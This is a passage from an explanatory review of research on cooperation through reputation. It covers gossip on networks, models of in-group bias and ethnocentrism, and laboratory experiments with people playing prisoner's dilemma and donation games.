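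Suppose Cleo uses this rule and is about to play a defector who has just defected against Ben. If Ben cooperated with Cleo last time, she counts the defection against him as bad and defects too. If Ben defected against her, she counts it as justified and cooperates with the defector. When half of all acts are defections, as they roughly are at the start, she cooperates with the defector half the time and, by the same reasoning, defects against an unconditional cooperator half the time. The rule then doesn't distinguish between the two, while connected reciprocity always does.

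Almost full cooperation would not last under this rule. If acts are unrelated to each other, the share of cooperative acts changes from x to x² + (1 − x)² each period. If 1% of acts are defections, about 2% are in the next period and about 4% in the one after, and the share keeps rising until half of all acts are defections. On the grid with memory, stern judging also did worst in a version that checked the recipient's last act. Neither result is much evidence about how stern judging performs when everyone agrees on each person's reputation.

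### The same contest on a lattice

Connected reciprocity had a smaller advantage on a regular lattice. There, each agent belonged to a group of four who all knew each other, and had one more neighbour outside the group. Unconnected reciprocity could win if enough agents started with it.

This is because the two strategies now usually consult the same people. If Cleo and Ann belong to the same group, Cleo knows two of Ann's three other neighbours. A randomly chosen contact is therefore shared two times in three, compared with about one in ten on the random network. Connected reciprocity also has a disadvantage on the lattice, because an agent shares no contacts with its neighbour outside the group and so has no information to use when they play.

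The copying rule also mattered here. When agents copied their best-performing neighbour and tit-for-tat was absent, defectors took over large populations. Cooperation survived when agents copied any neighbour who had done better than they had, and denser networks favoured it. When agents copied only the best neighbour, cooperation did not rise steadily with density. Podder and colleagues later modelled local imitation as copying the best neighbour, so they may have understated how much local imitation can help.

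### When gossip has to reach the listener

Jan Majewski and Francesca Giardini reached a less encouraging result in *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks* (2025). In a trust game, one agent decides how much of its resources to send to another. The amount triples, and the recipient decides whether to return some of it. Cooperators refuse partners whose reputation is below a threshold, and defectors usually keep what they receive.

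Groups of 16 to 36 agents gossip along networks of friendship and antipathy recorded among real people. Whether an agent passes on news depends on its relationships with the listener and with the agent the news is about, and on whether the news is good or bad. Cooperators finished ahead of defectors in 31% of runs with this gossip and in 43% of runs where everyone knew everyone's average record.

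A simpler version, in which gossip spread through the network without these detailed rules, gave nearly the same result as the realistic one. The shortage of information therefore seems to matter more than how people choose whom to tell.

Everyone started with 20 units. Cooperators ended up about 0.5 units richer with local gossip than with full information, and defectors about 8 units richer, so cooperators were worse off only relative to defectors. Cooperators with little information trusted more strangers, which created more wealth for everyone but benefited defectors most.

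This appears to contradict Podder and colleagues, who found that local reputation did little harm, because "local" covers three different ways of learning about a partner.

| Model | Whom agents play with | How they learn a partner's reputation | Whose strategy they can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podder and colleagues | Anyone | Ask one of the partner's neighbours | Neighbours' or anyone's |
| Righi and Takács | Neighbours | Check how the partner treated a shared contact, or any of its contacts | Neighbours' |
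| Majewski and Giardini | Anyone, or mostly neighbours | Rely on experience and whatever gossip has reached them | Nobody's |

In the first model, only an agent's neighbours observe it, but a stranger can question them at any time. If the neighbours see everything the agent does, local reputation is almost as good as global reputation. In the trust game, an agent can't ask about the partner it is about to meet and has to wait for gossip to arrive through its own friends, who may have no connection with that partner.

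Agents may receive little information through gossip. Each run has 1,000 gossip exchanges. In a group of 25, each agent has 24 others to hear about, so there are 600 combinations of a listener and a subject. Even if every exchange passed something on, an agent would hear about each of the others fewer than twice, on average, in the whole run.

The two models give more similar results when agents in both have little information. Cooperation also collapses in the model of Podder and colleagues when δ is low and the neighbours an agent questions have seldom seen anything recent. Much of the difference between their results may therefore depend on whether agents can find information when they need it.

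Other differences could contribute. Agents in the trust game never change type, so the result is about who earns more over ten rounds, while Podder and colleagues measure cooperation after up to 3,000 time-steps of copying. Even with full information, cooperators in the trust game came out ahead in fewer than half the runs, so local gossip can't be the only reason they did badly. Agents also gossiped on one network and played on another. Majewski and Giardini suggest that cooperation might have done better if the two had overlapped, which fits the success of shared contacts in Righi and Takács's model.

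A direct test would change the trust game only by letting agents question one of a partner's previous partners before sending anything. If cooperators then did nearly as well as with full information, access to previous partners would explain most of the gap between local gossip and full information.

Gossip can be useful even when it doesn't spread far. Without it, agents in the trust game needed about ten times as many rounds of direct experience before a suitable threshold helped cooperators tell their partners apart.

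### Gossip that travels faster than defectors

In *Localised Reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toman and Yorke-Smith (2021) varied how far gossip can reach. Their agents are cooperators or defectors that move around a grid, play with those they meet, and need energy to survive and reproduce. They remember up to five recent defectors and avoid playing with them. They can also ask agents within one, two or three cells for warnings, which in a square neighbourhood covers the surrounding 8, 24 or 48 cells.

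Cooperators flourished if gossip travelled faster than agents could move. Otherwise, defectors could take over the whole population. Remembering more defectors or sharing more details about them did little more than slightly speed up the outcome.

This supports the idea that access to information matters more than where it is stored. A defector that can move beyond the range of gossip keeps finding partners who haven't been warned about it. It couldn't do this in the model of Podder and colleagues, where every new partner can question its neighbours. However, all gossip on this grid was accurate, and Toman and Yorke-Smith warn that errors could make cooperators avoid each other.

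In *The evolution of cooperation based on indirect reciprocity and spatial locality*, Chen, Suzuki and Arita (2020) also made play and the spread of reputations local, but in a continuous two-dimensional space instead of on a grid. They used the same three strategies and four assessment rules as the studies of the ring and the grid with memory. When agents stayed in place, cooperation fell as locality weakened. This seems to conflict with Toman and Yorke-Smith's grid, where cooperation benefited when gossip reached further. But weaker locality in the continuous space affected play as well as reputation, so defectors may have gained access to more victims even as more agents heard about them.

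Cooperation could emerge in a population of defectors only if discriminators appeared in a cluster, because a lone discriminator has nobody to exchange help with, whatever its neighbours know about it.

Chen and colleagues then let agents move closer to those who had helped them and away from those who had refused. This raised cooperation if agents kept moving for long enough. Such movement would tend to bring together pairs who support each other, which random swaps on the line of cells had broken up. Because agents move according to how others treated them personally, some of this gain may come from direct reciprocity, even though discriminators still use reputation to decide whom to help.

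## Models of in-group bias

In-group bias on the line of cells meant giving to neighbours of equal reputation, so agents changed groups whenever their reputations changed. Most research on in-group bias concerns more lasting groups, such as nationalities, whose members can favour each other for several reasons. They may prefer anyone with their own label, whatever that person has done. They may follow the same rules towards everyone but share news only within their group, so outsiders more often seem undeserving. Or they may know insiders individually but judge each outsider by the reputation of the outsider's group.

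If reputations stay within groups, donors can favour insiders without wanting to, or even knowing who belongs to which group.

### Labels on a grid

In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) studied agents that can see only each other's labels. Their grid has 50 by 50 cells and starts empty. Each agent has one of four labels, a rule for whether to help neighbours with the same label, and another rule for neighbours with different labels. An agent may therefore help all its neighbours, none of them, only those with its own label, or only those with other labels.

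At the start of each round, one agent with random traits arrives. Every agent then starts with a 12% chance of reproducing, which changes as it plays with its neighbours in the four adjacent cells. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3. Agents then reproduce in random order, if they have an empty cell next to them. Offspring inherit the label and both rules, each of which has a 0.5% chance of mutating. Finally, each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

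An agent that exchanges help with four neighbours has a 20% chance of reproducing. A defector that receives help from four neighbours has a 24% chance, and an agent that helps four defectors has an 8% chance, which is below the death rate.

Near the end of 2,000 rounds, 75% of agents helped only agents with their own label, 15% helped everyone, 8% helped nobody and 2% helped only agents with other labels. Doubling or halving the main settings made little difference.

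### What the label marks

These agents have no reputations and don't respond to how others treated them, so neither direct nor indirect reciprocity can explain the cooperation. *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism* (2013) traces it to family ties. The code for its experiments is in the Computational Model Library as *Variations on the Ethnocentrism Model of Hammond and Axelrod*.

The experiments separated the effect of the grid from the effect of the labels. With random partners, four meetings per round and no labels, about 3% of agents cooperated. On the grid without labels, 80% did. With labels but random partners, 10% favoured their own label and 86% helped nobody. The grid therefore produces most of the cooperation, and it does so because offspring live beside their parents. When Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) placed offspring in random cells instead, the results were similar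 to those with random partners.

The next table shows who an agent's neighbours are in the original model. Relatives are agents descended from the same immigrant.

| | Same label | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative** | 71.2% | 3.5% |
| **Unrelated** | 8.7% | 16.6% |

A neighbour with the same label is a relative 89% of the time. An agent that refuses to help neighbours with other labels turns away about two thirds of its unrelated neighbours but fewer than 5% of its relatives. The label is therefore a fairly accurate way to recognise relatives, and the agent mostly helps them. These relatives probably follow the same strategy.

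When agents that could recognise relatives directly competed with agents that favoured their own label, the first group made up 76% of the population and the second 16%. Labels also stopped being useful when they no longer ran in families. Once offspring had a 30% chance of a new label, agents that helped everyone became more common than agents that favoured their own label. Larger neighbourhoods also weakened the bias. Favouring one's own label did best with six neighbours, and with 16 it only tied with helping nobody.

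Labels don't raise the total amount of help. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) found that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. A rough calculation, which assumes that all strategies face the mix of neighbours in the table, is consistent with this. In the original model, agents that favour their own label help about 80% of their neighbours, and about 75% of decisions across all strategies are to help. Without labels, 80% of agents cooperate, and they help everyone. In-group bias spreads on this grid because it saves the cost of helping unrelated neighbours.

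### When both groups favour the same label

In Hammond and Axelrod's model, offspring inherit a label and a strategy together. In *Imitating the winner leads to discrimination*, by contrast, Jensen and Bornholdt (2017) let agents change strategy but not label. They gave each of 10,000 agents on a square lattice a meaningless blue or green label, and agents could copy a strategy from any neighbour of either colour.

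The strategies are to help everyone, nobody, only blue agents or only green agents. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by b. When an agent copies a neighbour, its chance of choosing a neighbour with payoff p is proportional to e^(wp), where w is the strength of selection.

Under weak selection, the results followed the b/c > k rule. With four neighbours, nearly everyone helped everyone if b was above 4, and almost nobody helped if b was well below 4. Under stronger selection, with b above 4, there were whole regions where agents helped only those with the more common local label. Even agents with the less common label followed this rule, so they received no help.

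A calculation not in the paper suggests why they would adopt a strategy that hurts them. Suppose b = 5 and every agent has three blue neighbours and one green.

| What everyone does | A blue agent earns | A green agent earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps everyone | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Helps only blue agents | 17 | −3 | 12 |
| Helps only its own label | 12 | 4 | 10 |

Blue agents earn slightly more if everyone helps only blue agents than if everyone helps everyone. If agents mostly copy their richest neighbour, the blue agents' strategy therefore spreads, even to green agents. Ordinary in-group bias makes nobody richer than general cooperation does, which is why Jensen and Bornholdt think it would not spread in their model.

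Helping only blue agents resembles the discriminator's choice rule, with the label in place of a reputation. Blue agents count as good and green ones as bad, whatever they do. Unlike an agent with a bad reputation, a green agent can never earn a better label.

When b was slightly below 4 and selection was strong, the pattern reversed, and everyone helped only the local minority. The calculation above doesn't explain this reversal. Favoured minority agents would earn even more than favoured majority agents, because each has only one neighbour to help, but there are also fewer of them to copy. The paper doesn't explain why the balance between these two effects changes near b = 4.

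Raising b can't always restore equal treatment. In a simplified version, agents stand in a line, and only one of them is green. One end of the line helps everyone, and the other helps only blue agents. Discrimination is more likely to take over if

e^(2w) > 1 + tanh(wb).

With b = 5, this requires w to be above about 0.33. The threshold never exceeds about 0.35, however large b is. At w = 0.35, a neighbour that earns 1 more than another is about 1.4 times as likely to be copied.

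Jensen and Bornholdt found similar patterns on random networks and a ring. They predict more discrimination in highly competitive societies, but this prediction depends on agents copying success regardless of whether it came from the strategy or the label. Green agents that compared themselves only with other green agents would have less reason to copy a strategy that works for blue agents.

### Bias towards a strategy

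Bias can also depend on how others play. *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) models unconditional cooperators, defectors and a third type of agent on a square lattice. The third type never helps defectors, but it can be more or less generous to cooperators than to its own type. The paper calls this strategy tit-for-tat, although these agents recognise other agents' strategies immediately and don't need to remember past acts.

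A normal gift costs the donor 0.1 and gives the recipient 1. At this cost, cooperators die out on the lattice if they face only defectors. When biased agents are the third type, and give their own members a normal gift and cooperators one and a half times as much, all three strategies survive in a cycle in which defectors replace cooperators, cooperators replace biased agents, and biased agents replace defectors.

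When the biased agents give their own type only a tenth of a normal gift, they eventually take over the entire lattice, even though the smaller gift makes them weaker. Cooperators first replace most of them quickly, and defectors then replace the cooperators. A few isolated clusters of biased agents survive and slowly spread among the defectors, who receive no gifts from them. This doesn't happen in a well-mixed population, because biased agents can't form clusters isolated from the cooperators.

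The winning agents in this case are fifteen times more generous to cooperators than to their own type, so their success does not support in-group bias. Their success also does little for welfare, because once they have taken over, each pair of gifts leaves an agent with 0.09, compared with 0.9 for normal gifts.

### When reputations stay within the group

None of these models includes reputations. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, add reputations and remove the preference for insiders. All agents are discriminators and judge insiders and outsiders by the same assessment rule. One observer in each group watches every act and shares its verdict with the group, so members of the same group always agree. Different groups may disagree because their observers make mistakes independently.

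As on the ring, observers who disagree about a recipient also disagree about the donor under stern judging. Under simple standing, they agree about any donor who helps. If two groups each wrongly consider 1% of a third group bad, they disagree about almost 2% of its members. Under stern judging, the disagreements grow until each group considers only half of all outsiders good. This process created the two camps on the ring, but here the groups exist from the start.

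Let θ be the chance that a donor and a recipient belong to the same group, and μ the chance that an observer makes a mistake. When mistakes are rare, the shares of recipients who get help are as follows.

| Assessment rule | Insiders | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Simple standing | 1 − μ | 1 − μ(1 + θ)/θ | 1 − μ/θ |
| Stern judging | 1 − μ | 1/2 | (1 + θ)/2 − μθ |

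(The paper's text adds the final μθ under stern judging instead of subtracting it, but its own table is correct.)

In a population of ten groups, where 60% of meetings are within a group and 1% of judgements are mistaken, insiders get help 99% of the time under both simple standing and stern judging. Outsiders get help about 97% of the time under simple standing, but only 50% under stern judging. Switching from simple standing to stern judging lowers the overall rate of help from 98% to 79%. If b = 5 and c = 1, average earnings from one turn as donor and one as recipient fall from 3.93 to 3.18.

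Simple standing seems clearly better, but it is less stable in this example. Discriminators resist unconditional cooperators only if

b/c < 1/(1 − θ),

which is 2.5 here. An unconditional cooperator avoids refusals that outsiders might consider unjustified, and with b = 5 this leaves it about 0.017 better off than a discriminator. Under stern judging, discriminators resist both cooperators and defectors if b/c is above about 1.64. The more biased rule is therefore the more stable one.

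More contact between groups doesn't reduce the bias under stern judging. If only 20% of meetings are within a group, outsiders still get help half the time, but they now make up most recipients, so the overall rate of help falls to 60%. Stability also requires a higher benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c), above about 3.86.

Nakamura and Masuda also let different groups use different rules. With 20 groups and b = 2, groups using stern judging earned more than groups using simple standing. With b = 6, they earned more when many groups used stern judging but less when few did. Either rule could therefore persist once it was common.

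Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) found the same effect with two equal groups in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*. Sharing information within groups led to favouritism, most strongly under stern judging, but fully public or fully private information did not. According to *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), Kessinger and colleagues (2023) found that cooperation can collapse if information stays within groups.

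### One reputation for a whole group

People often know little about individual outsiders and rely on what they have heard about the outsiders' group. Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, assumes that donors know the personal reputations of insiders but only the group reputations of outsiders. The model has infinitely many groups, each of infinite size, and everyone agrees about the reputations they can see.

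Observers may use different assessment rules in three situations: when insiders judge how a member treats other insiders, when insiders judge how a member treats outsiders, and when outsiders judge how a member treats people from other groups. In the third situation, the judgement changes the reputation of the member's whole group. Masuda tested all 65,536 combinations of the 16 possible rules for each situation and the 16 donor choice rules.

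Apart from those in which nobody gains anything, 588 combinations resist any single agent with a different choice rule. All of them require

b × r > c,

where r is the share of meetings within a group. The condition has the same form as qb > c because only insiders can punish a single defector. In an infinite group, one member's behaviour doesn't affect the group's reputation, so outsiders keep helping the defector. With b = 5, c = 1 and r = 0.6, a defector in a fully cooperative population earns 2 from outsiders and nothing from insiders, while everyone else earns 4.

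Masuda then tested the combinations against whole groups that follow a different choice rule. Of the combinations that survived, 270 lead to full cooperation within groups but differ in how they treat outsiders. The table uses the same values of b, c and r.

| Outcome | How insiders judge a member's treatment of outsiders | How outsiders judge it | Outsiders who get help | Payoff | Combinations |
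|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Simple standing, stern judging or shunning | Simple standing or stern judging | All | 4 | 18 |
| Partial favouritism | Simple standing or stern judging | Image scoring or shunning | Half | 3.2 | 12 |
| Complete favouritism | They accept refusals | Any rule | None | 2.4 | 240 |

Cooperation between groups therefore requires group members to disapprove when a fellow member refuses to help a deserving outsider. They have reason to, because such refusals damage the group's reputation, and everyone in the group then loses help. Outsiders must also excuse justified refusals. If they don't, only half of all groups have good reputations, and donors refuse to help the rest.

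Complete favouritism accounts for most of the stable combinations. Masuda doesn't model how norms evolve, so these counts show which combinations could persist but not how likely each one is.

No assessment norm in the model can support both full cooperation and favouritism. Persuading individuals to help outsiders would therefore have no lasting effect unless people also changed how they judge refusals. If observers must use one rule in all three situations, favouritism disappears, and only full cooperation under simple standing or stern judging is stable.

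Applying one standard to everybody removes the bias only if groups also agree on reputations. In the model where reputations stay within groups, groups could disagree, and a single standard still led to bias. Here, everyone shares the same view of each group, so a single standard removes it.

### When stereotypes help and when they spread

Kawakatsu and colleagues let donors choose between individual reputations and stereotypes. An observer forms a stereotype by judging one random member of a group and applying the verdict to everyone in it. Stereotypes are less accurate than individual reputations, but they can increase cooperation if people share them more widely, because agreement matters more than detail. Cooperation was highest when everyone used whichever kind of reputation was shared more widely, and mixing the two usually reduced it.

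Under stern judging, stereotyping could spread and persist even when it reduced cooperation. When all information was public, agents evolved to give up stereotypes even if looking up individual reputations greatly reduced their payoffs and everyone would have had higher payoffs by stereotyping.

*Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, by Stewart and Raihani (2023), models people who use experience instead of reputations. They rely on direct experience with those in their social circle and on stereotypes with everyone else. According to the summary in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, they can become too pessimistic about whether outsiders will cooperate.

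Wei and colleagues study stereotypes about the general reputation of a population without groups. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, the number of stable cooperative combinations of norm and choice rule rose from 25 without stereotyping to 44 when rare mutants stereotyped 20% of the time, and to 60 when they always did. However, only the mutants stereotype in this model, so the increase reflects how badly they do against the established rule. Stereotyping also adds no protection against defectors, who refuse to help anyone, whatever they believe about the recipient.

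### How prejudice evolves

Whitaker and colleagues let prejudice evolve in their 2018 model. Each of the 100 agents has a fixed trait, which places it in a subpopulation, and a level of prejudice α between 0 and 1. An agent's group consists of all agents with the same trait and level of prejudice. When an agent meets an outsider, it multiplies the outsider's reputation by 1 − α and compares the result with its own reputation.

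Suppose a rank-based donor has a score of 3 and meets an outsider with a score of 5. If α = 0.5, the donor treats the outsider's score as 2.5 and refuses to help. Insiders apply the same discount when they judge the refusal, so the donor's reputation among them doesn't suffer. As in Masuda's model, insiders excuse refusals that they would condemn if the recipient were an insider.

Oddly, prejudice improves the standing of outsiders with negative scores under this formula. With α = 0.5, for example, a score of −4 counts as −2. This probably mattered little, because a donor with a positive score would refuse such outsiders anyway.

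A gift reduced the giver's payoff by 70% of what the recipient gained. Prejudice started at zero and could arise only by mutation, yet it became common within 10,000 generations when agents could also evolve whom they met and whom they copied. They came to meet and copy mostly members of their own groups. Prejudiced agents avoided the loss from helping outsiders and still received help from insiders, while unprejudiced agents helped outsiders who often gave nothing back.

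Whitaker and colleagues then fixed the shares of games and copying that took place within groups. More games within groups increased both cooperation and prejudice. More copying from the whole population increased cooperation and reduced prejudice, although the level of prejudice varied more. The table shows three ways to reach a cooperation rate of about 70%.

| Games within the group | Copying within the group | Average prejudice |
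|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

When everyone started fully prejudiced, dividing the population into more subpopulations reduced prejudice, but only if about 90% of games were with outsiders. With a single subpopulation, all unprejudiced agents belong to the same group, so they can't help each other in games with outsiders. With several subpopulations, they can meet as outsiders and exchange help. The result therefore depends partly on the unusual way the model defines a group.

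By contrast, when half of games and half of copying took place inside groups, prejudice became much more common with two subpopulations of 90 and 10 agents than with two of 50. It spread quickly in the smaller subpopulation, where a successful prejudiced agent was more likely to be copied, and then reached the larger one through copying across the whole population.

### When bias adds to cooperation

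Bias can raise total cooperation when help for everyone would not survive. On the lattice with unconditional cooperators, defectors and biased agents, cooperation died out if the biased agents were left out. When they were included, some help survived, even if their gifts to each other were only a tenth of the normal size. In Jensen and Bornholdt's model, when everyone helped only the local minority, about a quarter of possible gifts took place at benefits where almost nobody would have helped under weak selection.

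The case for bias is weaker when full cooperation is also possible. In Masuda's model, both full cooperation and complete favouritism require b × r to exceed c. Favouritism therefore doesn't make cooperation possible at a lower benefit, and in the example it reduces everyone's payoff from 4 to 2.4. It also doesn't benefit one group at another's expense, because all groups lose the same amount of help from outsiders.

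A label that both groups favour redistributes help, but one group loses far more per agent than the other gains. In the example with three blue neighbours and one green, each blue agent gains 1 compared with general cooperation, while each green agent loses 19.

The three populations with a cooperation rate of about 70% come closest to a pure redistribution of help. They give about the same amount, but more of it goes to insiders where prejudice is high. These populations also differ in their patterns of contact and copying, so comparing them doesn't show that prejudice could rise or fall within one society without changing the total amount of help.

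## Experiments with people

Experiments can test whether fixed neighbours help people to cooperate, and whether people use the reputation rules that work in the models. In most network experiments, however, participants must either cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them in each round, so they cannot help one neighbour and refuse another, as a discriminator would.

### Fixed neighbours

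In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 1,229 Spanish students aged 17 and 18 on two networks. On a grid of 25 by 25 cells, 625 students had four neighbours each. The other 604 were on an uneven network, where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours. For each neighbour who cooperated, a student earned 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting. Students earned nothing from neighbours who defected. After each round, students saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

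Cooperation started at about 60%, soon fell to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30% over 51 rounds. The results on the two networks were almost identical. The students also played 59 rounds with neighbours who changed every round, and cooperation was low from the start. This comparison is less informative because the same students played both parts, and habits from the first may have carried over to the second.

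Theory predicted more cooperation because agents in the models copy successful neighbours, but the students did not do this. The differences in earnings they could see did not predict what they did next. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had also cooperated. Those who had just defected hardly responded to their neighbours, and may even have cooperated less when more neighbours cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation, and argue that it makes the shape of the network irrelevant.

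Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, reached the opposite conclusion when they tested the b/c > k rule with people arranged in a ring. In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and a benefit six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed but declined when the researchers reshuffled positions every round.

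The second experiment took place online, with 1,163 people in groups of about 24. Rand and colleagues set b/c and k each at 2, 4 or 6 and ran four groups for each of the nine combinations. In the three combinations that satisfy the rule, cooperation fell at first but was stable in the second half of the 15 rounds. It kept falling in the other six.

Cooperators also formed clusters only when b/c exceeded k. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in the other treatments, but not in these.

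### Why the results differ

Most earlier experiments had found no benefit from fixed neighbours, and Rand and colleagues point out that most of them didn't satisfy the rule. In a lattice experiment by Arne Traulsen and colleagues, for example, the benefit was three times the cost and everyone had four neighbours. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analyses what appears to be the same experiment. It had 400 players, in 15 groups with fixed neighbours and 10 groups where neighbours changed after every interaction. The players cooperated much less than the models predict.

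This explanation doesn't work for the Spanish grid, which did satisfy the rule. Its game has no separate b and c, but a general form of the rule replaces b/c with

(R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S),

where R is the payoff when both cooperate, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. In the donation game, this equals b/c. With the students' payoffs of 7, 10, 0 and 0 it is 17/3, or about 5.67, which is well above four.

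Rand and colleagues offer two reasons to discount the Spanish result. One is that the experiment ran only once on each network, so it provides just two independent observations. But cooperation declined in nearly the same way on both networks, which would be unlikely if the decline were due to chance.

The other reason is that teenagers may experiment more, and a cooperator who defects on a whim breaks up a cluster. In the online experiment, people surrounded by cooperators switched from cooperating to defecting 5.1% of the time when b/c exceeded k, and 14.1% of the time otherwise. According to the theory, even a rate of 5.1% raises the b/c threshold for four neighbours from 4 to 4.99. The Spanish grid's b/c was 5.67, only slightly higher. If the students defected on a whim much more often than the online players, the theory would predict that cooperation fails.

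It is less clear that the rule works for the reason the theory gives. Rand and colleagues didn't show that their participants copied neighbours who earned more. They suggest that people may instead cooperate as long as they don't end up worse off than if everyone defected. When b/c exceeds k, the benefit from one cooperating neighbour covers the cost of cooperating with all k. But cooperation declined on the Spanish grid even though a cooperator there could never earn less than zero, the payoff when everyone defects.

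Direct reciprocity may also play a part. Punishment is more precise when people have few neighbours, because they take the same action towards all of them. Someone with two neighbours who punishes a defector also hurts one innocent neighbour, while someone with six hurts up to five. Reshuffling neighbours removes both clusters and direct reciprocity, so it can't show which of them sustained cooperation. Rand and colleagues reply that people also met the same neighbours repeatedly in the treatments where cooperation declined. Repeated meetings are therefore not enough to sustain cooperation, but they may still matter when there are few neighbours.

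The evidence for a threshold at exactly k is also modest. Cooperation in the final round was higher when b/c was above k than when the two were equal (p = 0.034). The difference between treatments that satisfied the rule and those that didn't had a p-value of 0.047 after the researchers controlled for b/c itself. Both p-values are just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review by Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021), concludes that population structure is not enough to solve the problem of cooperation in human groups. Having fixed neighbours seems to help only when cooperation is very valuable and each person has few neighbours.

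### Records and a choice of partners

People outside the laboratory can usually drop a neighbour who treats them badly. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that cooperation stayed high when participants could change partners often, but not when they could do so rarely. Participants cut links with defectors and formed new ones with cooperators. They needed to know who had defected to do this, so the result could be due to the information, the choice of partners or both.

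Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, showed participants either none of the other players' past actions or each player's last one, three or five, depending on the treatment. They ran 24 sessions with 243 people in groups of 17 to 25, using the same payoffs as on the Spanish grid. Everyone started on a ring with four neighbours. After each of the 25 rounds, participants could cut any of their links and propose up to five new ones.

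| Past acts shown | Acts that were cooperative | Possible links in place at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 85% |
| 1 | 49% | 61% |
| 3 | 58% | 61% |
| 5 | 59% | 61% |

Without records, participants knew how many neighbours had cooperated but not which ones, so they could still cut links but could not target defectors. Since a link to a defector cost nothing, most people collected as many links as they could, and cooperation fell from about 50% to about 20%.

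Cuesta and colleagues conclude that reputation is what really fosters cooperation. But their experiment shows only that choosing partners doesn't foster cooperation without information about them. Because all participants could change partners, it doesn't show whether information alone would be enough. The Spanish grid gives some idea, because students there saw their neighbours' last acts but couldn't leave them.

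| | Can people change partners? | Do they know who defected? | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish grid | No | Yes, in the last round | About 30% |
| Cuesta and colleagues, no records | Yes | No | About 20% |
| Cuesta and colleagues, with records | Yes | Yes | 50–60% |

The comparison is rough because the groups differed in size and age and played for different lengths of time, but it suggests that people needed both. This makes sense when they must treat all neighbours alike, because they can act on one person's bad reputation only by cutting the link.

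The records also show how people turn a list of acts into a reputation. The more often somebody had cooperated, the more likely others were to accept a link, and the latest act had extra weight. With five acts on show, people were about equally willing to accept somebody who had cooperated three times and then defected, and somebody who had cooperated only twice but did so most recently. If w is the extra weight of the latest act, this means that

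(1 − w) × 3/5 = (1 − w) × 2/5 + w,

which gives w = 1/6. A fit to all the data gave 0.165, the figure that Xia and colleagues later used for discriminators on a grid. In the experiment, however, it describes how people chose partners, and not how they decided whether to help. With three acts on show, the weight was 0.28.

Most people kept a good but imperfect record. They typically cooperated two or three times in a row before defecting, and those with five visible acts had usually cooperated in two to four of them.

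### Knowing about neighbours or about everyone

The records in that experiment covered the whole group. Gallo and Yan (2015), in *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, tested whether it matters whose records people can see. Their 364 online participants formed links and then decided whether to pay for a benefit to everyone they were linked to. In some groups, people knew the past acts of only those they were already linked to, while in others they knew everyone's. The researchers also varied whether people could see the whole network of links, which gave four treatments.

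Cooperation was almost twice as high when everyone's past acts were visible, according to the University of Cambridge's summary, *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* (2015). Seeing who was linked to whom did not change the overall level of cooperation.

All four treatments allowed people to choose partners, so the difference must come from the information. This experiment is also the closest comparison of local and global information in people. Local information did badly, unlike in the simulations of Podder and colleagues, where it did little harm. Agents in those simulations could ask a stranger's neighbours about the stranger, whereas participants who saw only their own contacts' records knew nothing about a possible new partner, much like the agents who had to wait for gossip in the trust game.

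When people could see both the records and the network, the most cooperative participants formed a separate community. They cut links with less cooperative people and refused their offers to reconnect. Each interaction in this community was worth 23% more than one in the less cooperative community. Gallo notes that excluding people for defecting is easier to defend than excluding them for something neutral, such as an accent.

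Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2019) found in *Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World* that uncertainty about reputations significantly reduced cooperation. It made people more forgiving towards defectors and encouraged opportunism. How fast the network could change mattered much less. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that cooperation fails when partners rarely change, unless the two experiments compared different speeds.

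### Reputation when people cannot choose partners

To isolate reputation, an experiment has to prevent people from choosing their partners but let them treat each partner differently. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016) came close to this. In the experiment, 156 participants played repeated two-person prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some learned only the outcomes of their own games, while others learned the outcomes of every game in the group. The extra information didn't increase cooperation. Reputation may have added little because the repeated games already allowed direct reciprocity.

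Reputation works better when people play as donors and recipients. In a 2005 experiment by Gary Bolton and colleagues, donors knew either nothing about the recipient, only the recipient's last act, or both that act and how the person it affected had behaved. Donors cooperated most when they had all this information. They were also more willing to help someone who had refused to help a bad recipient than someone who had refused to help a good one, as simple standing and stern judging require.

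Reputation can therefore influence people who don't choose their partners. No one has run the same experiment on a fixed network where donors can help one neighbour and refuse another, so the kind of model that Sasaki and colleagues simulated on a ring has not been tested directly with people.

### How people judge a refusal

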